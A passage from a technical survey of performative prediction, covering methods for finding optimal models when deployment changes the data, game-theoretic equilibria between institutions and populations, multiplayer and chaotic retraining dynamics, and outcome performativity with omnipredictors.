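For example, suppose the outcome always equals the forecast. If we pool the outcomes from forecasts of 0 and 1 equally, half are 0 and half are 1, so a prediction of 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.25. Deploying the average forecast, 0.5, makes every outcome 0.5, so the same prediction has no error. With the biased coin, the chance of heads is linear in θ, so the average model produces data with the same distribution as the pooled data, and the condition holds for any loss. The condition fails in the market example, where forecasts of 1 and −1 both make the outcome 0, but their average, 0, makes the outcome 2 or −2.

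Miller and colleagues prove that mixture dominance holds if the loss is convex in the data and the distribution map is a location-scale family. In such a family, deploying θ turns each original example z₀ into

(Σ₀ + Σ(θ))z₀ + μ₀ + Mθ,

where Σ(θ) is linear in θ. The model can thus change the spread of the data as well as their centre. A location family is the case without Σ(θ). The market example isn't a location-scale family because its spread depends on the size of the forecast and not on its sign.

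For location-scale families, the risk can be convex even when the effects are strong. Suppose the loss is also strongly convex in the data, with constant γ_z. The curvature of the performative risk is then at least

γ − 2εβ + γ_z(s² + r²),

where s is the least that the centre of the data moves per unit of change in the parameters, in any direction, and r is the same for the spread. If the outcome is εθ plus noise and the loss is half the squared error, then γ, β and γ_z are all 1, s is ε, and r is 0. With ε = 3, the formula gives 1 − 6 + 9 = 4. The risk is 2θ² plus a constant, with its minimum at 0, although retraining would triple θ in every round.

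Miller and colleagues also give an election example in which a forecast of a large margin keeps voters at home. The forecast is x·θ, where x might be past polling averages, and the margin is g(x) + μ·θ plus noise. The forecast error is then g(x) + (μ − x)·θ plus noise. This is linear in θ, so its square is convex, and the risk is therefore convex however large μ is.

A loss that is linear in the data doesn't provide this extra curvature. This is why a stable model could be the worst available in the earlier example, which is also a location family. Logistic loss isn't strongly convex in the features either, so the theory guarantees a convex risk in the credit-scoring simulator only when the model's effect on the data is weak.

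### Estimating the slope from perturbed models

Even when the risk is convex, the learner needs to know which direction reduces it, and can estimate only the learning part of the gradient from its data. Derivative-free methods estimate the full gradient by deploying slightly different models and comparing their losses. For example, in the pricing problem of Zachary Izzo and colleagues, a price θ leads to an average demand of 6 − 1.5θ, and the loss is minus the revenue. Suppose the current price is 1.

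1. The company charges 0.9, sells 4.65 units per customer on average, and earns 4.185.
2. It charges 1.1, sells 4.35 units, and earns 4.785.
3. Revenue rose by 0.6 over a price difference of 0.2, so the estimated slope is 3.
4. With a step size of 0.1, the company raises the price to 1.3, where it earns 5.265 instead of 4.5.

An ordinary gradient step would have raised the price to 1.45. At the optimal price of 2, the estimated slope is 0, so the search stops.

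With d parameters, measuring the slope in each direction this way takes 2d deployments. Miller and colleagues instead test a method by Flaxman and others that deploys one model per step, θ + hu, where u is a random direction of length 1 and h is a small number. It estimates the gradient as

(d/h) × PR(θ + hu) × u.

In the pricing problem with h = 0.1, the estimated slope of revenue is 47.85 if the company tries the higher price and −41.85 if it tries the lower one. The two estimates average to 3, but the company needs many such steps before its estimates average close to that value. Random variation between customers adds more noise. If individual demand has a standard deviation of 1, even the two-price estimate has a standard error of about 0.3 with 500 customers at each price.

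The learner needs to know that the risk is convex, but nothing about how people react. The method takes on the order of d²/δ² examples to get within δ of the lowest risk. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) compares how many examples different estimators need when the risk isn't convex, and *Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-order Methods via Exponentially-shifted Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) aims to reduce the extra examples needed when there are many parameters. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the search to reinforcement learning, where an agent's policy changes the environment it acts in.

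### Learning the response, then optimizing offline

The company in the pricing problem could also use the demand figures themselves. Prices of 1 and 3 lead to average demands of 4.5 and 1.5. If the company knows that demand is a straight line, it can work out from these two points that average demand at price θ is 6 − 1.5θ. It can then calculate the revenue at every price and choose 2, which gives the highest revenue.

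Miller and colleagues' two-stage method searches for an optimal model in any location family, where deploying a model with parameters θ shifts the data by Mθ for a fixed matrix M. In the first stage, the learner deploys n models with random parameters, collects one example from each, and estimates M by least squares. It then deploys the model with all parameters at zero, which does not shift the data, and collects n more examples. In the second stage, it simulates the data for any candidate θ by adding its estimate of Mθ to each of these n examples. It picks the candidate with the lowest average loss on the simulated data, without further deployments.

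The two-stage method needs on the order of d/δ examples if the data form a location family, the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and there are about as many features as parameters. In the credit-scoring simulator with weak effects, it needed only a few thousand examples, while the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. With ε = 100, far outside the range the theory covers, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy. Miller and colleagues could not get the derivative-free method to work at that setting despite extensive tuning. However, the simulated borrowers form a location family, so the two-stage method assumed the correct form of response from the start.

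### Performative gradient descent

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) proposes a method between these two, called performative gradient descent. The method assumes that the learner knows the shape of the data distribution but not how the distribution's parameters f(θ) depend on the model θ. For example, the data may follow a normal distribution whose mean f(θ) shifts with θ.

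1. The learner takes a few ordinary gradient steps and estimates f(θ) after each deployment.
2. It regresses the changes in f on the changes in θ over recent deployments, which shows how fast f responds.
3. It computes the learning part of the gradient from the current data, and the steering part from the estimated response and the known shape.
4. It takes a step down the sum of the two parts, deploys the new model, and returns to step 2.

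If the company has already charged 0.9 and then 1, it has seen demand fall from 4.65 to 4.5, a rate of −1.5 per unit of price. The slope of revenue at a price of 1 is demand plus price times this rate, or 4.5 + 1 × (−1.5) = 3. This matches the answer from the derivative-free method, but the company never has to charge a price just to measure the slope.

*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to obtain the steering part. One requires knowing the distribution's shape, and the other requires a rule for how deployment moves each example.

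The regression in step 2 needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters. This is feasible for a score with ten weights, but a small neural network with 3,000 parameters would need 3,000 deployments before the method could start properly. The main convergence theorem covers only models with one parameter, normal data with a fixed spread, and a convex performative risk. It also assumes a bounded loss, which rules out squared error on normal data, so it doesn't strictly cover the paper's regression experiment. The guarantee stops improving once the error in estimating f dominates, which happens after about 40 deployments for an error of 0.01, ignoring constants.

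In that experiment, the outcome depends on a feature x with a slope of 1.67 + 1.67θ, where θ is the slope the model predicts. The loss is half the squared error plus a penalty of about 1.67θ². Retraining and repeated gradient descent converged to the stable model, while performative gradient descent converged to the optimal one. Izzo and colleagues report that the optimal model's loss was less than a tenth of the stable model's. The constants in their appendix give the following values.

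| Model | Predicted slope | Actual slope | Loss | Part of the loss due to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 8.00 | 15.02 | 202 | 106 |
| Optimal | −0.84 | 0.26 | 5.6 | 1.2 |

The penalty causes this large gap. Without it, the model with a predicted slope of −2.49 would match the actual slope exactly and be both stable and optimal. Retraining would move away from that model, multiplying the distance to it by 1.67 each round. The penalty lowers this factor to 0.89, so retraining converges, but to a model that predicts about half the actual slope. As in Hardt's video example, this isn't the stable model of the original loss. The experiment is therefore better evidence against penalizing a model to make retraining converge than against stable models in general. The gap was much smaller in a simulated spam filter, where performative gradient descent ended with a loss about 9% below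 that of repeated gradient descent.

### Ruling out models without deploying them

The methods so far optimize only the final model, but the models deployed during the search also make errors. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) accounts for these errors with performative regret, which is the sum, over all rounds, of the deployed model's performative risk minus the lowest possible performative risk.

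This resembles a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler learns about a machine's payout only by playing it. A learner in performative prediction sees more than the payout. After deploying θ, it has data from D(θ) and can calculate the loss of any other model φ on them. If φ were deployed instead, the data would move by at most ε‖θ − φ‖. With L as the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data, this gives

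DPR(θ, φ) − Lε‖θ − φ‖ ≤ PR(φ) ≤ DPR(θ, φ) + Lε‖θ − φ‖.

The learner can discard φ if its lower limit is above the upper limit of some other model.

In the coin example with μ = ε = 0.2 and candidates from 0 to 1, L is 2 and Lε is 0.4. Suppose the learner deploys the stable model, 0.25, which has a loss of 0.1875. On the resulting data, another model φ has a loss of 0.1875 + (φ − 0.25)², so its performative risk is at least

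0.1875 + (φ − 0.25)² − 0.4|φ − 0.25|.

Deploying the stable model, 0.25, gives a loss of 0.1875. The lower bound on the loss from deploying another model φ is above 0.1875 whenever φ is more than 0.4 away from 0.25, so a learner who sees the data from this one deployment can rule out every model above 0.65. A learner who saw only the loss could not rule out any model. If the learner who saw the data deploys 0.35 next, the loss is 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.35² = 0.1835, which rules out the stable model and everything above 0.59.

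In each phase of the full algorithm, the learner spreads a grid over the remaining models and deploys the grid's models one at a time, each for long enough to estimate the losses to within a set tolerance. After each deployment, it discards any models the new data rule out. The next phase uses half the tolerance and a finer grid. The grid spacing is the tolerance divided by Lε, so when performative effects are weak, the learner can use a coarse grid and needs few deployments.

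Jagadeesan and colleagues don't assume that the risk is convex, or even that it changes smoothly with the parameters. After T rounds, the final model's risk is within about

T^(−1/(k+2)) × (Lε)^(k/(k+2))

of the lowest possible. Here k, the zooming dimension, is at most the number of parameters and is smaller if few models come close to the optimum. The learner does have to know limits on L and ε, and if it sets ε too low, it may discard the optimal model. For location families, a second algorithm estimates M as it goes along and always deploys the model that looks best under the most favourable estimate. Its average regret per round shrinks like 1/√T, again without convexity.

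### The price of a wrong response model

The two-stage method assumes a location family, and performative gradient descent assumes a known shape of distribution. Real people rarely fit either exactly. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, ask what the learner loses if its assumption is wrong. Their procedure generalizes the two-stage method. The learner deploys random models, fits the unknown parameters of some response model to the resulting data, and minimizes the risk that the fitted response model implies. They prove that the performative risk of the resulting model exceeds the lowest possible by at most

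2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all models, between the true performative risk and the risk implied by the best-fitting response model. Collecting more data does not reduce it. The statistical error comes from fitting the response model to n examples, and for many problems it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The factor of 2 appears because the learner may underestimate the risk of the model it picks and also overestimate the risk of the true optimum.

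In another coin example, the learner forecasts heads with probability θ, and the true probability is ½ + μθ + ηθ². The learner wrongly assumes that the probability is ½ + βθ and fits β by deploying forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, the fitted β is μ + 0.75η. If μ = η = 0.1, the error hardly matters, since the learner chooses 0.635 and the true optimum is 0.634. The error matters more if η doubles to 0.2.

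| Forecast with μ = 0.1, η = 0.2 | θ | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.649 | 0.228 |
| Plug-in, with the wrong response model | 0.750 | 0.219 |
| Optimal | 1.000 | 0.200 |

The wrong response model still does better than ignoring the response, but only because it correctly predicts the direction in which people move. The general bound is much weaker. If 95% of people react as the response model predicts, the other 5% react arbitrarily, and the loss is at most 1 in absolute value, it allows a permanent excess risk of 4 × 0.05 = 0.2.

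In simulations by Lin and Zrnic, the plug-in method quickly reached an excess risk that reflected how wrong its response model was, and stayed there. Derivative-free descent improved slowly, and greedy deployment soon settled at a suboptimal model. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the same kind of bound to conclude that the plug-in method estimates the optimum accurately if the misspecification is small enough.

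In the Kenyan phone experiment, a rare use of this approach outside simulations, researchers fitted a response model to people's reactions to random payments. The fitted model closely predicted the error of the rule they chose. A learner can make the same check by deploying its chosen model and comparing the resulting data with the response model's forecast. If the two agree, the response model is accurate for that deployment but may still be inaccurate for the models the learner rejected.

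### Hard to optimize even with a known response

Once the learner has a response model, it can minimize the implied risk without new data, but doing so may take too much computation. In strategic classification, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues had already shown that finding the optimal classifier is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for a very large class of problems, and most researchers believe that no such method exists.

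*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* extends this to local optima. In its setting, an institution accepts or rejects each type of person in a finite population and knows exactly what each change of features costs them. A classifier is locally optimal if the institution can't improve it by switching its decision on a single type. Finding such a classifier is PLS-hard, where PLS is a class of problems in which the goal is to find a solution that no small change improves. A locally optimal classifier always exists because improvements can't go on forever in a finite population, but reaching one may take exponentially many improvements.

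The proof starts from a network with weighted links. The task is to split the nodes into two groups so that moving any one node to the other group doesn't increase the total weight of the links between them. Anagnostides and colleagues turn this into a classification problem.

- Each link becomes a group of qualified people. A larger group of unqualified people can imitate them, so the institution does best to reject both.
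- Each node becomes a group of unqualified people. The qualified people on a link can pass as members of the node at either end, so the institution can let them in by accepting one of those nodes.
- Accepting a node also lets in its unqualified members. If they are half as numerous as the qualified people on the node's links, the net gain from a classifier is half the weight of the links between accepted and rejected nodes.

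Improving the classifier is then the same as improving the split. Like the hardness result for stable models, this is a worst-case result. It concerns classifiers that can treat every type of person separately. A bank that only has to choose one threshold on a score can try all the values in its simulation.

### What the search asks of people

The table compares the guarantees, leaving out constants, for finding a ten-parameter model whose risk is within 0.01 of the lowest. The last two rows are for the worst case, in which the zooming dimension is also ten.

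| Method | What the learner has to assume | Examples or rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative-free descent | The performative risk is convex | 1,000,000 |
| Two-stage | A location family, and a smooth, strongly convex loss | 1,000 |
| Plug-in with one unknown response parameter | A response model that is nearly right | 10,000, plus a permanent error |
| Ruling out models, Lε = 1 | Limits on L and ε | 10²⁴ |
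| Ruling out models, Lε = 0.01 | Limits on L and ε | 10,000 |

In the basic versions of the first three methods, each exploratory example is collected under a different model. This takes less time if people react only to the model that scores them, because a lender could then score a thousand applicants with a thousand different models at once, much as the Kenyan researchers randomized payments. Evan Munro has studied a setting of this kind. Izzo and colleagues assume instead that everyone faces the same model at any one time, so each new model takes a new round.

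They consider the number of rounds practical because many systems already receive updates every few days. But loan applicants adjust far more slowly, so data from a scoring model's first few days would mostly reflect their reaction to the previous model. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) adapts performative gradient descent to populations that adjust gradually, with a convergence guarantee. In the paper's experiments, the adapted method substantially outperformed earlier ones.

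All of these methods learn either by trying models on people or by modelling people's reactions, and fitting the reaction model usually requires trials too. In the two-stage method, the trial models have random weights, many with the wrong sign, so some applicants would face a lender that counts unpaid debts in their favour. Performative regret accounts for such trials, but only through the learner's own loss. An applicant whom a trial model wrongly refuses may lose a house, and regret includes that harm only if the institution has written it into the loss function.

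## Stability as a Nash equilibrium, optimality as a Stackelberg equilibrium

Retraining treats the data as fixed, while a search for the optimal model accounts for how the data change in response to the model. Each approach corresponds to a standard equilibrium concept in game theory. Two players' choices form a Nash equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing only their own choice. In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player (the leader) commits to a choice, and the other (the follower) then picks the best reply. The leader's best commitment and the reply to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium.

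Hardt and colleagues introduce strategic classification with the example of the number of books in a pupil's home, which is highly correlated with success at school. If a school used this number for admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads. Suppose the school gives the number either a large or a small weight, and families either buy extra books or don't. The table gives made-up figures for the school's error rate and the families' benefit, net of the cost of the books.

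| | Families don't buy | Families buy |
|---|---|---|
| Large weight | 10% errors, benefit 0 | 20% errors, benefit 2 |
| Small weight | 14% errors, benefit 0 | 22% errors, benefit −1 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the school uses a large weight and families buy. The school would make more errors with a small weight on the same data, and families would lose their benefit if they stopped buying. But if the school moves first and commits to the small weight, buying is no longer worthwhile for families, and the school's error rate is 14% instead of 20%.

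The school gains from the commitment, not just from the timing. Once families have decided not to buy books, the school could cut its errors to 10% by switching to the large weight, but families who expect that switch will buy books after all.

### From the game to the two kinds of model

In performative prediction, the institution chooses a model and the population chooses the data. If the population's best reply to any model θ is the distribution D(θ), an institution that commits to θ incurs loss PR(θ). The best commitment, which is the institution's choice in a Stackelberg equilibrium, is therefore the performatively optimal model. Perdomo and colleagues state this equivalence for strategic classification.

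In a Nash equilibrium, the data are the population's best reply to the model, so they follow D(θ). The model is the institution's best reply to the data, so it is the best fit to D(θ), which makes it stable by definition. Conversely, a stable model and the data it induces satisfy both conditions, so they form a Nash equilibrium. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) proves the same equivalence for a decision maker who minimizes a cost under constraints that depend on an agent's best response.

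In the school example, the large weight is stable and the small weight is optimal. A school that retrains moves from the small weight to the large one, because each retraining fits the weight to the families' latest decision.

Stable models are the Nash equilibria of the game in which the population chooses only the data. An optimal model is also a Nash equilibrium, but of a larger game in which the population chooses a plan that specifies a reply to every model the institution might deploy. If that plan is D, the institution's best choice is the optimal model. Hardt and colleagues describe the Stackelberg equilibrium as a "perfect equilibrium" of this larger game.

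At the Stackelberg equilibrium, the institution never does worse than at a stable point, because it could always commit to the stable model and the population would respond with the same data. In both outcomes the institution moves first, so this comparison doesn't show that leading is better than following.

### What the analogy assumes

The first assumption is that people choose their best response. Jagadeesan and colleagues say that optimal models are Stackelberg equilibria if D(θ) is a best response under "some unspecified utility function". *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) says that the literature on strategic classification generally assumes people know the classifier exactly, and studies people who have to estimate it from examples. If their estimates are wrong, some would gain by changing their features, so a stable model and its data aren't a Nash equilibrium in the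 ordinary sense.

A theorist can always restore the equilibrium by inventing a player whose only aim is to produce D(θ). The equivalence then holds for any distribution map, but it doesn't show whether real people are content with their choices.

The second assumption is that the distribution map fully describes the population's reply. People who are indifferent between two replies might choose either, and the leader's loss can depend on which. Hardt and colleagues assume that people make no change when that is among their best replies. The map also doesn't show any game within the population. On a road network, for example, one driver's best route depends on the routes of the others, so the reply to a forecast is itself an equilibrium among drivers.

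The analogy is loosest when outcomes change without anyone choosing them. A borrower who defaults because the bank charged a high interest rate did not choose to default as a best response to the bank's model. The definitions of stability and optimality still apply, but stability then means only that the institution has no reason to retrain, not that both sides are content. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) suggest a reading that fits this case better, in which a single predictor plays a game against itself because the accuracy of its current model depends on the models it deployed before.

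### Earlier prediction games

Early work on adversarial learning used zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues object that classifying people is rarely zero-sum, because a good college and a good student both benefit from admission. In 2011, Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer introduced Stackelberg prediction games, which need not be zero-sum. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes their model, in which an attacker sees the predictor and then changes the data. In the Nash prediction games that followed in 2012, both sides act at once. The two kinds of game differ in much the same way as optimality and stability do, and they were introduced years before performative prediction.

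Finding the leader's best commitment means solving one optimization problem inside another, because the leader must work out the attacker's reply to each candidate model. According to *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021), such problems are generally NP-hard, which severely limits the use of Stackelberg prediction games.

Hardt and colleagues kept the order of play but defined the equilibrium for the whole population instead of a particular sample, so they also had to prove that a classifier learned from examples works on new people. They found a fast method for separable costs. In the simplest case, each set of features has a price, and moving from one set to another costs the difference in price. Suppose a book costs 0.1 and acceptance is worth 2. A household will buy up to 19 books to get in. Whatever rule the school publishes, any household fewer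 than 20 books short of the smallest accepted number will buy its way in. The households that get in are therefore always those above some threshold on the original number of books, so the school only has to find the best threshold, however complicated the true pattern is.

They tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier, even when there was little gaming and the model of the spammers' costs was partly wrong. Later work mostly keeps the same order of play. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), for example, a firm announces a classifier first and people respond.

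### The slower side leads

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order of play depends on how fast each side adapts. If a spam filter stays in place for months, the filter leads, and spammers do best to write emails that pass it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, and they do best to write emails that will get past the filter after it has retrained.

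Zrnic and colleagues cite a real case in which drivers on a ride-sharing platform logged off together. The platform's algorithm raised prices in response to the apparent shortage, and the drivers then came back. An institution that can retrain faster than people adapt can therefore choose its role. Zrnic and colleagues call it proactive if it updates more slowly than the population and reactive if it updates faster.

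They prove that both roles lead to an equilibrium, under conditions on the losses and on how people learn.

- A proactive institution can use the derivative-free method from the search for an optimal model. If its performative risk is convex and people have long enough to react, its average excess loss after T releases shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many releases.
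- A reactive institution only has to refit its model to the current data, for example by gradient descent. The average losses of both sides approach those of the equilibrium in which the population leads.

The second result relies on a population that learns how the institution responds to its actions. If people only respond to the current model and the institution only refits to the current data, neither side anticipates the other. The process is then plain retraining, and if it converges, it reaches a stable model whichever side updates faster.

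### When both sides prefer the population to lead

Their linear regression example shows why an institution might want to follow. With one feature, it can be simplified as follows. The original feature x averages 0 and has a variance of 1, and the outcome is x plus noise. People can raise their feature by up to 2 without changing their outcome, and they want a high prediction. The institution predicts θx and minimizes half the squared error. If everyone raises their feature by μ, its loss above the unavoidable noise is

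½[(1 − θ)² + θ²μ²],

which is lowest at θ = 1/(1 + μ²). People's average gain is μθ.

If the institution leads, people respond to any positive θ with the full shift of 2, and the best commitment is θ = 0.2. This model is also stable, because it is the best fit to data with a shift of 2. If the population leads, it anticipates that a larger shift will lead the institution to give the feature less weight. A shift of μ gives the population a gain of μ/(1 + μ²), which is highest at μ = 1.

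| | θ | Shift μ | Institution's loss above the noise | People's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution leads | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Population leads | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Institution commits to θ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.625 | 1.0 |

The institution and the population both do better when the population leads. The institution then has a lower loss than under the performatively optimal model, which is possible because performative risk assumes the model stays fixed while people respond. The last row shows that the institution can't get the same result by committing to θ = 0.5, since people would then have no reason to hold back.

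Zrnic and colleagues prove that in their linear regression setting, neither side does worse when the population leads, and both do strictly better if people can move by more than 1. This conclusion depends on the model having no constant term, because a constant term would cancel a uniform shift regardless of who led.

The population also has to act as one player to lead. At θ = 0.5, one person who raises their feature by 2 instead of 1 gains 1.0 instead of 0.5 and barely affects the next model. If everyone reasons this way, the shift returns to 2 and the model to 0.2. Drivers who log off together can lead, but thousands of separate loan applicants probably can't.

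Following can also be better when the two sides have opposing interests. Suppose a filter can block only one of two kinds of spam. If it commits first, spammers send the other kind, but if it moves second, it blocks whatever they send. Zrnic and colleagues note that following is never worse in a zero-sum game. This is consistent with a leader doing at least as well as at any stable point, because the filter game has no stable point unless the players randomize.

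Zrnic and colleagues simulated logistic regression with both sides learning by algorithm. The slower side used a derivative-free method, and the faster side used gradient descent. Each run used 100 examples and 50,000 updates by the slower side. In the first set of experiments, only people with a negative label could change their single feature, up to a fixed limit, and the faster side made 200 updates for each update by the slower side.

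| Limit on the change | Share with a positive label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% or 50% | Both sides do better if the population leads |
| 2 | 90% | The two equilibria coincide |
| 1 | 10%, 50% or 90% | The two equilibria coincide |

In the second set, people could change their features by any amount, with a penalty proportional to the square of the change. Both sides again did better when the population led and the penalty was small. With a penalty 20 times as large the gap was smaller, and it disappeared when 90% of people had a positive label. The simulations agree with the theory but provide no evidence that real populations learn to anticipate retraining.

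The distribution map isn't enough to find the equilibrium in which the population leads, because it describes how people respond to each model but not which models they prefer. Suppose everyone receives a bonus that depends only on the model in use. Nobody's best response changes, so the map stays the same, but a population that leads would now steer the institution towards models with a high bonus.

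Zrnic and colleagues assume that the population adapts at a fixed pace that the institution can measure. If people can also choose their pace and both sides want to lead, each may wait for the other. Zrnic and colleagues warn that this could prevent any interaction.

### Several predictors and one population

When banks compete for the same applicants, or several navigation apps influence the same traffic, each learner's data can depend on every learner's model. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) study this setting in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* and distinguish two equilibria. In a performatively stable equilibrium, each learner's model best fits the data that all the models together produce. In what they call a Nash equilibrium, each learner's model has the lowest loss when its own effect on the data is counted and the other learners' models are held fixed.

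"Nash" here refers to the game among the learners. Each learner in this equilibrium acts as a Stackelberg leader towards the population. Narang and colleagues acknowledge this second game but represent it through the distribution maps, and leave the study of both games together to future work.

Adding a second company to the earlier pricing problem shows the difference. Suppose each company's average demand is 6 − 1.5 × its own price + 0.5 × its rival's price, and its loss is minus its revenue.

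| | Price of each company | Demand | Revenue of each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibrium | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2.4 | 3.6 | 8.64 |
| Lowest total loss | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9.00 |

At the stable prices, neither company sells anything, so no price change would raise its revenue on its current sales records. At the Nash prices, each company has accounted for how its own customers react to its price. Both would earn more if they both charged 3, but either could then raise its revenue to about 9.38 by cutting its price to 2.5 while the other stayed at 3.

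A learner can check its part of a stable equilibrium from its own data, without knowing which other models are in use. But a stable model need not stay stable, because a competitor's new release changes everyone's data. Narang and colleagues prove that gradient methods, like retraining, find the stable equilibrium when the combined effects are weak enough. (Under stronger effects, learners can still reach a stable mixture, as Farina and Perdomo showed.)

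Finding a Nash equilibrium generally requires the game to be monotone. Roughly, if all learners move away from the equilibrium, steps down the slopes of their own losses must together bring them back toward it. The pricing game meets this condition. Finding the equilibrium then takes about as many examples as for a single learner, with d now the total number of parameters. Derivative-free methods need about d²/δ² examples, and about d/δ are enough if the data depend linearly on the models and each learner knows or estimates its own effect on them.

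Narang and colleagues assume that learners know each other's parameters because, they argue, if people can respond to a model, competitors can too. This assumption seems too strong for banks, since applicants can react to a decision without knowing the model behind it.

### When retraining becomes chaotic

Piliouras and Yu study several agents who predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds forecasting a price that their own trades move. Each agent divides a total weight of 1 among the features. The outcome moves against each agent's forecast in proportion to the agent's influence λ, which could stand for a fund's capital. This setting has a stable set of models that also minimizes total squared error, so stability and optimality coincide.

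Agents may still fail to reach it. They learn by exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the slope of the loss and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Take two uncorrelated features that are equally important, so that the stable model weights them evenly. If all agents start from the same model near this one, each round multiplies their distance from it by about

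1 − η(1 + Λ),

where η is the learning rate and Λ is the sum of the agents' influences. Suppose η = 0.1 and each agent's influence is 0.5. With 10 agents the factor is 0.4, and they converge. With 30 it is −0.6, so they overshoot but still converge. With 40 it is −1.1, and each round takes them further from the stable model. No single agent has become more influential or less careful, but each of them now responds to the combined effect of all 40.

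Piliouras and Yu prove that small enough learning rates always lead to the stable models in their setting. In the example, halving η would let the 40 agents converge. But for any fixed learning rate, they construct cases with only two features in which a large enough total influence causes chaos. The models then follow paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again, so a tiny difference in the starting point can make later models unpredictable.

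The same can happen with a single agent whose influence is large enough. Simulations with noisy gradients also showed both convergence and chaos. The proofs cover one learning algorithm and one kind of response, so they don't show that real markets behave this way.

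## Predictions that change only the outcome

A distribution map lets any part of the model change any part of the data. Most conditions in the theorems so far limit that freedom. Another way to limit it is to assume that a prediction can change the predicted outcome but not the features used to predict it. Researchers call this special case outcome performativity. For example, a dropout score may affect whether a pupil graduates, but it can't change the earlier test results used to compute it.

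Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, write the response as a function p*(x, ŷ). This is the probability that a person with features x has the outcome y = 1 after receiving ŷ, which may be a forecast or a decision such as extra tutoring. The features come from a fixed distribution, whatever model the learner deploys. The biased coins fit this description. If p is the predicted chance of heads, their response is

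p*(x, p) = ½ + μx + ε(p − ½).

The model now affects people only through the prediction each of them receives. If two models give a pupil the same score, she responds the same way to both, even if they score other pupils differently. Records collected under one model are therefore evidence about the other wherever the two agree. If the learner knows p*, it can also choose the best decision for each person separately by comparing the expected losses of the available decisions. With ten possible decisions, this requires computing ten expected losses per person and no assumption about convexity.

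The setting leaves out strategic classification, where people change their features. It also fits navigation apps badly, because a driver's travel time depends on the routes the app recommends to other drivers. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) studies how to detect outcome performativity by intervening, and describes the narrower assumptions that researchers often add. Some let the outcome change only if the model misclassifies the person. Others assume that people with similar features respond similarly to the same prediction. (It credits the concept to Celestine Mendler-Dünner and others, while Kim and Perdomo present it as their own and cite that work as having also considered the setting.)

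### One predictor for many goals

A school that trains a model to minimize (ŷ − y)² gets accurate forecasts. If it later decides that it cares more about raising the graduation rate, it needs a different loss, such as 1 − y, and has to search for an optimal model again. Kim and Perdomo propose to learn something that serves both goals: an estimate p̃(x, ŷ) of how each person would respond to each decision. For any loss ℓ, the learner then picks the decision

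f_ℓ(x) = the ŷ with the lowest expected ℓ(x, ŷ, y), where y = 1 with probability p̃(x, ŷ).

The estimate p̃ is a performative omnipredictor for a collection of losses L and a class of decision rules H if, for every loss ℓ in L, the performative risk of f_ℓ is at most δ above that of the best rule in H. Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues introduced omniprediction for ordinary supervised learning. Omniprediction is harder to achieve here because one loss may reward decisions that make y = 1 likely while another rewards decisions that make it unlikely.

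The true response p* is an omnipredictor for every loss, but it may be too complicated to learn, and fitting a simple approximation can fail completely. Kim and Perdomo's example has two equally common kinds of people, x = 1 and x = −1, and two decisions, ŷ = 1 and ŷ = −1. The probability that y = 1 is ½ + βxŷ. With β = 0.2, it is 70% when the decision matches the person and 30% when it doesn't. Suppose the learner assigns decisions at random and fits a logistic regression with one weight for x and one for ŷ. Half of each kind of person has y = 1, and so does half of the people under each decision. The best weights are therefore zero, and the model predicts 50% for every combination, so it can't help the learner choose a decision. Adding the product xŷ to the regression would solve this example, but in general the learner doesn't know which terms are missing.

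Kim and Perdomo instead use outcome indistinguishability, a standard that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2021. A predictor meets it if a chosen set of tests gives nearly the same results on real outcomes as on outcomes drawn at random from the predictor's own probabilities. Kim and Perdomo use two groups of tests, both of which compare losses.

- For every loss in L and every rule h in H, the expected loss of h according to p̃ must be within δ of its real performative risk.
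- For every loss in L, the same must hold for f_ℓ, the rule that p̃ itself recommends.

A predictor that passes both is an omnipredictor within 2δ, and the proof has three steps.

1. By the second group of tests, the real risk of f_ℓ is at most δ above the risk that p̃ implies for it.
2. The implied risk of f_ℓ is no higher than the implied risk of any h, because f_ℓ picks the best decision for each person according to p̃.
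3. By the first group, the implied risk of h is at most δ above its real risk.

The second group of tests is needed because the tests on H can miss errors in p̃ about actions that no rule in H takes. Suppose no rule in H ever sends a letter to a pupil's parents, and p̃ wrongly implies that letters raise the chance of graduating to 90%. Then p̃ would pass every test on H, but the school would send letters to all parents.

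### Building the predictor

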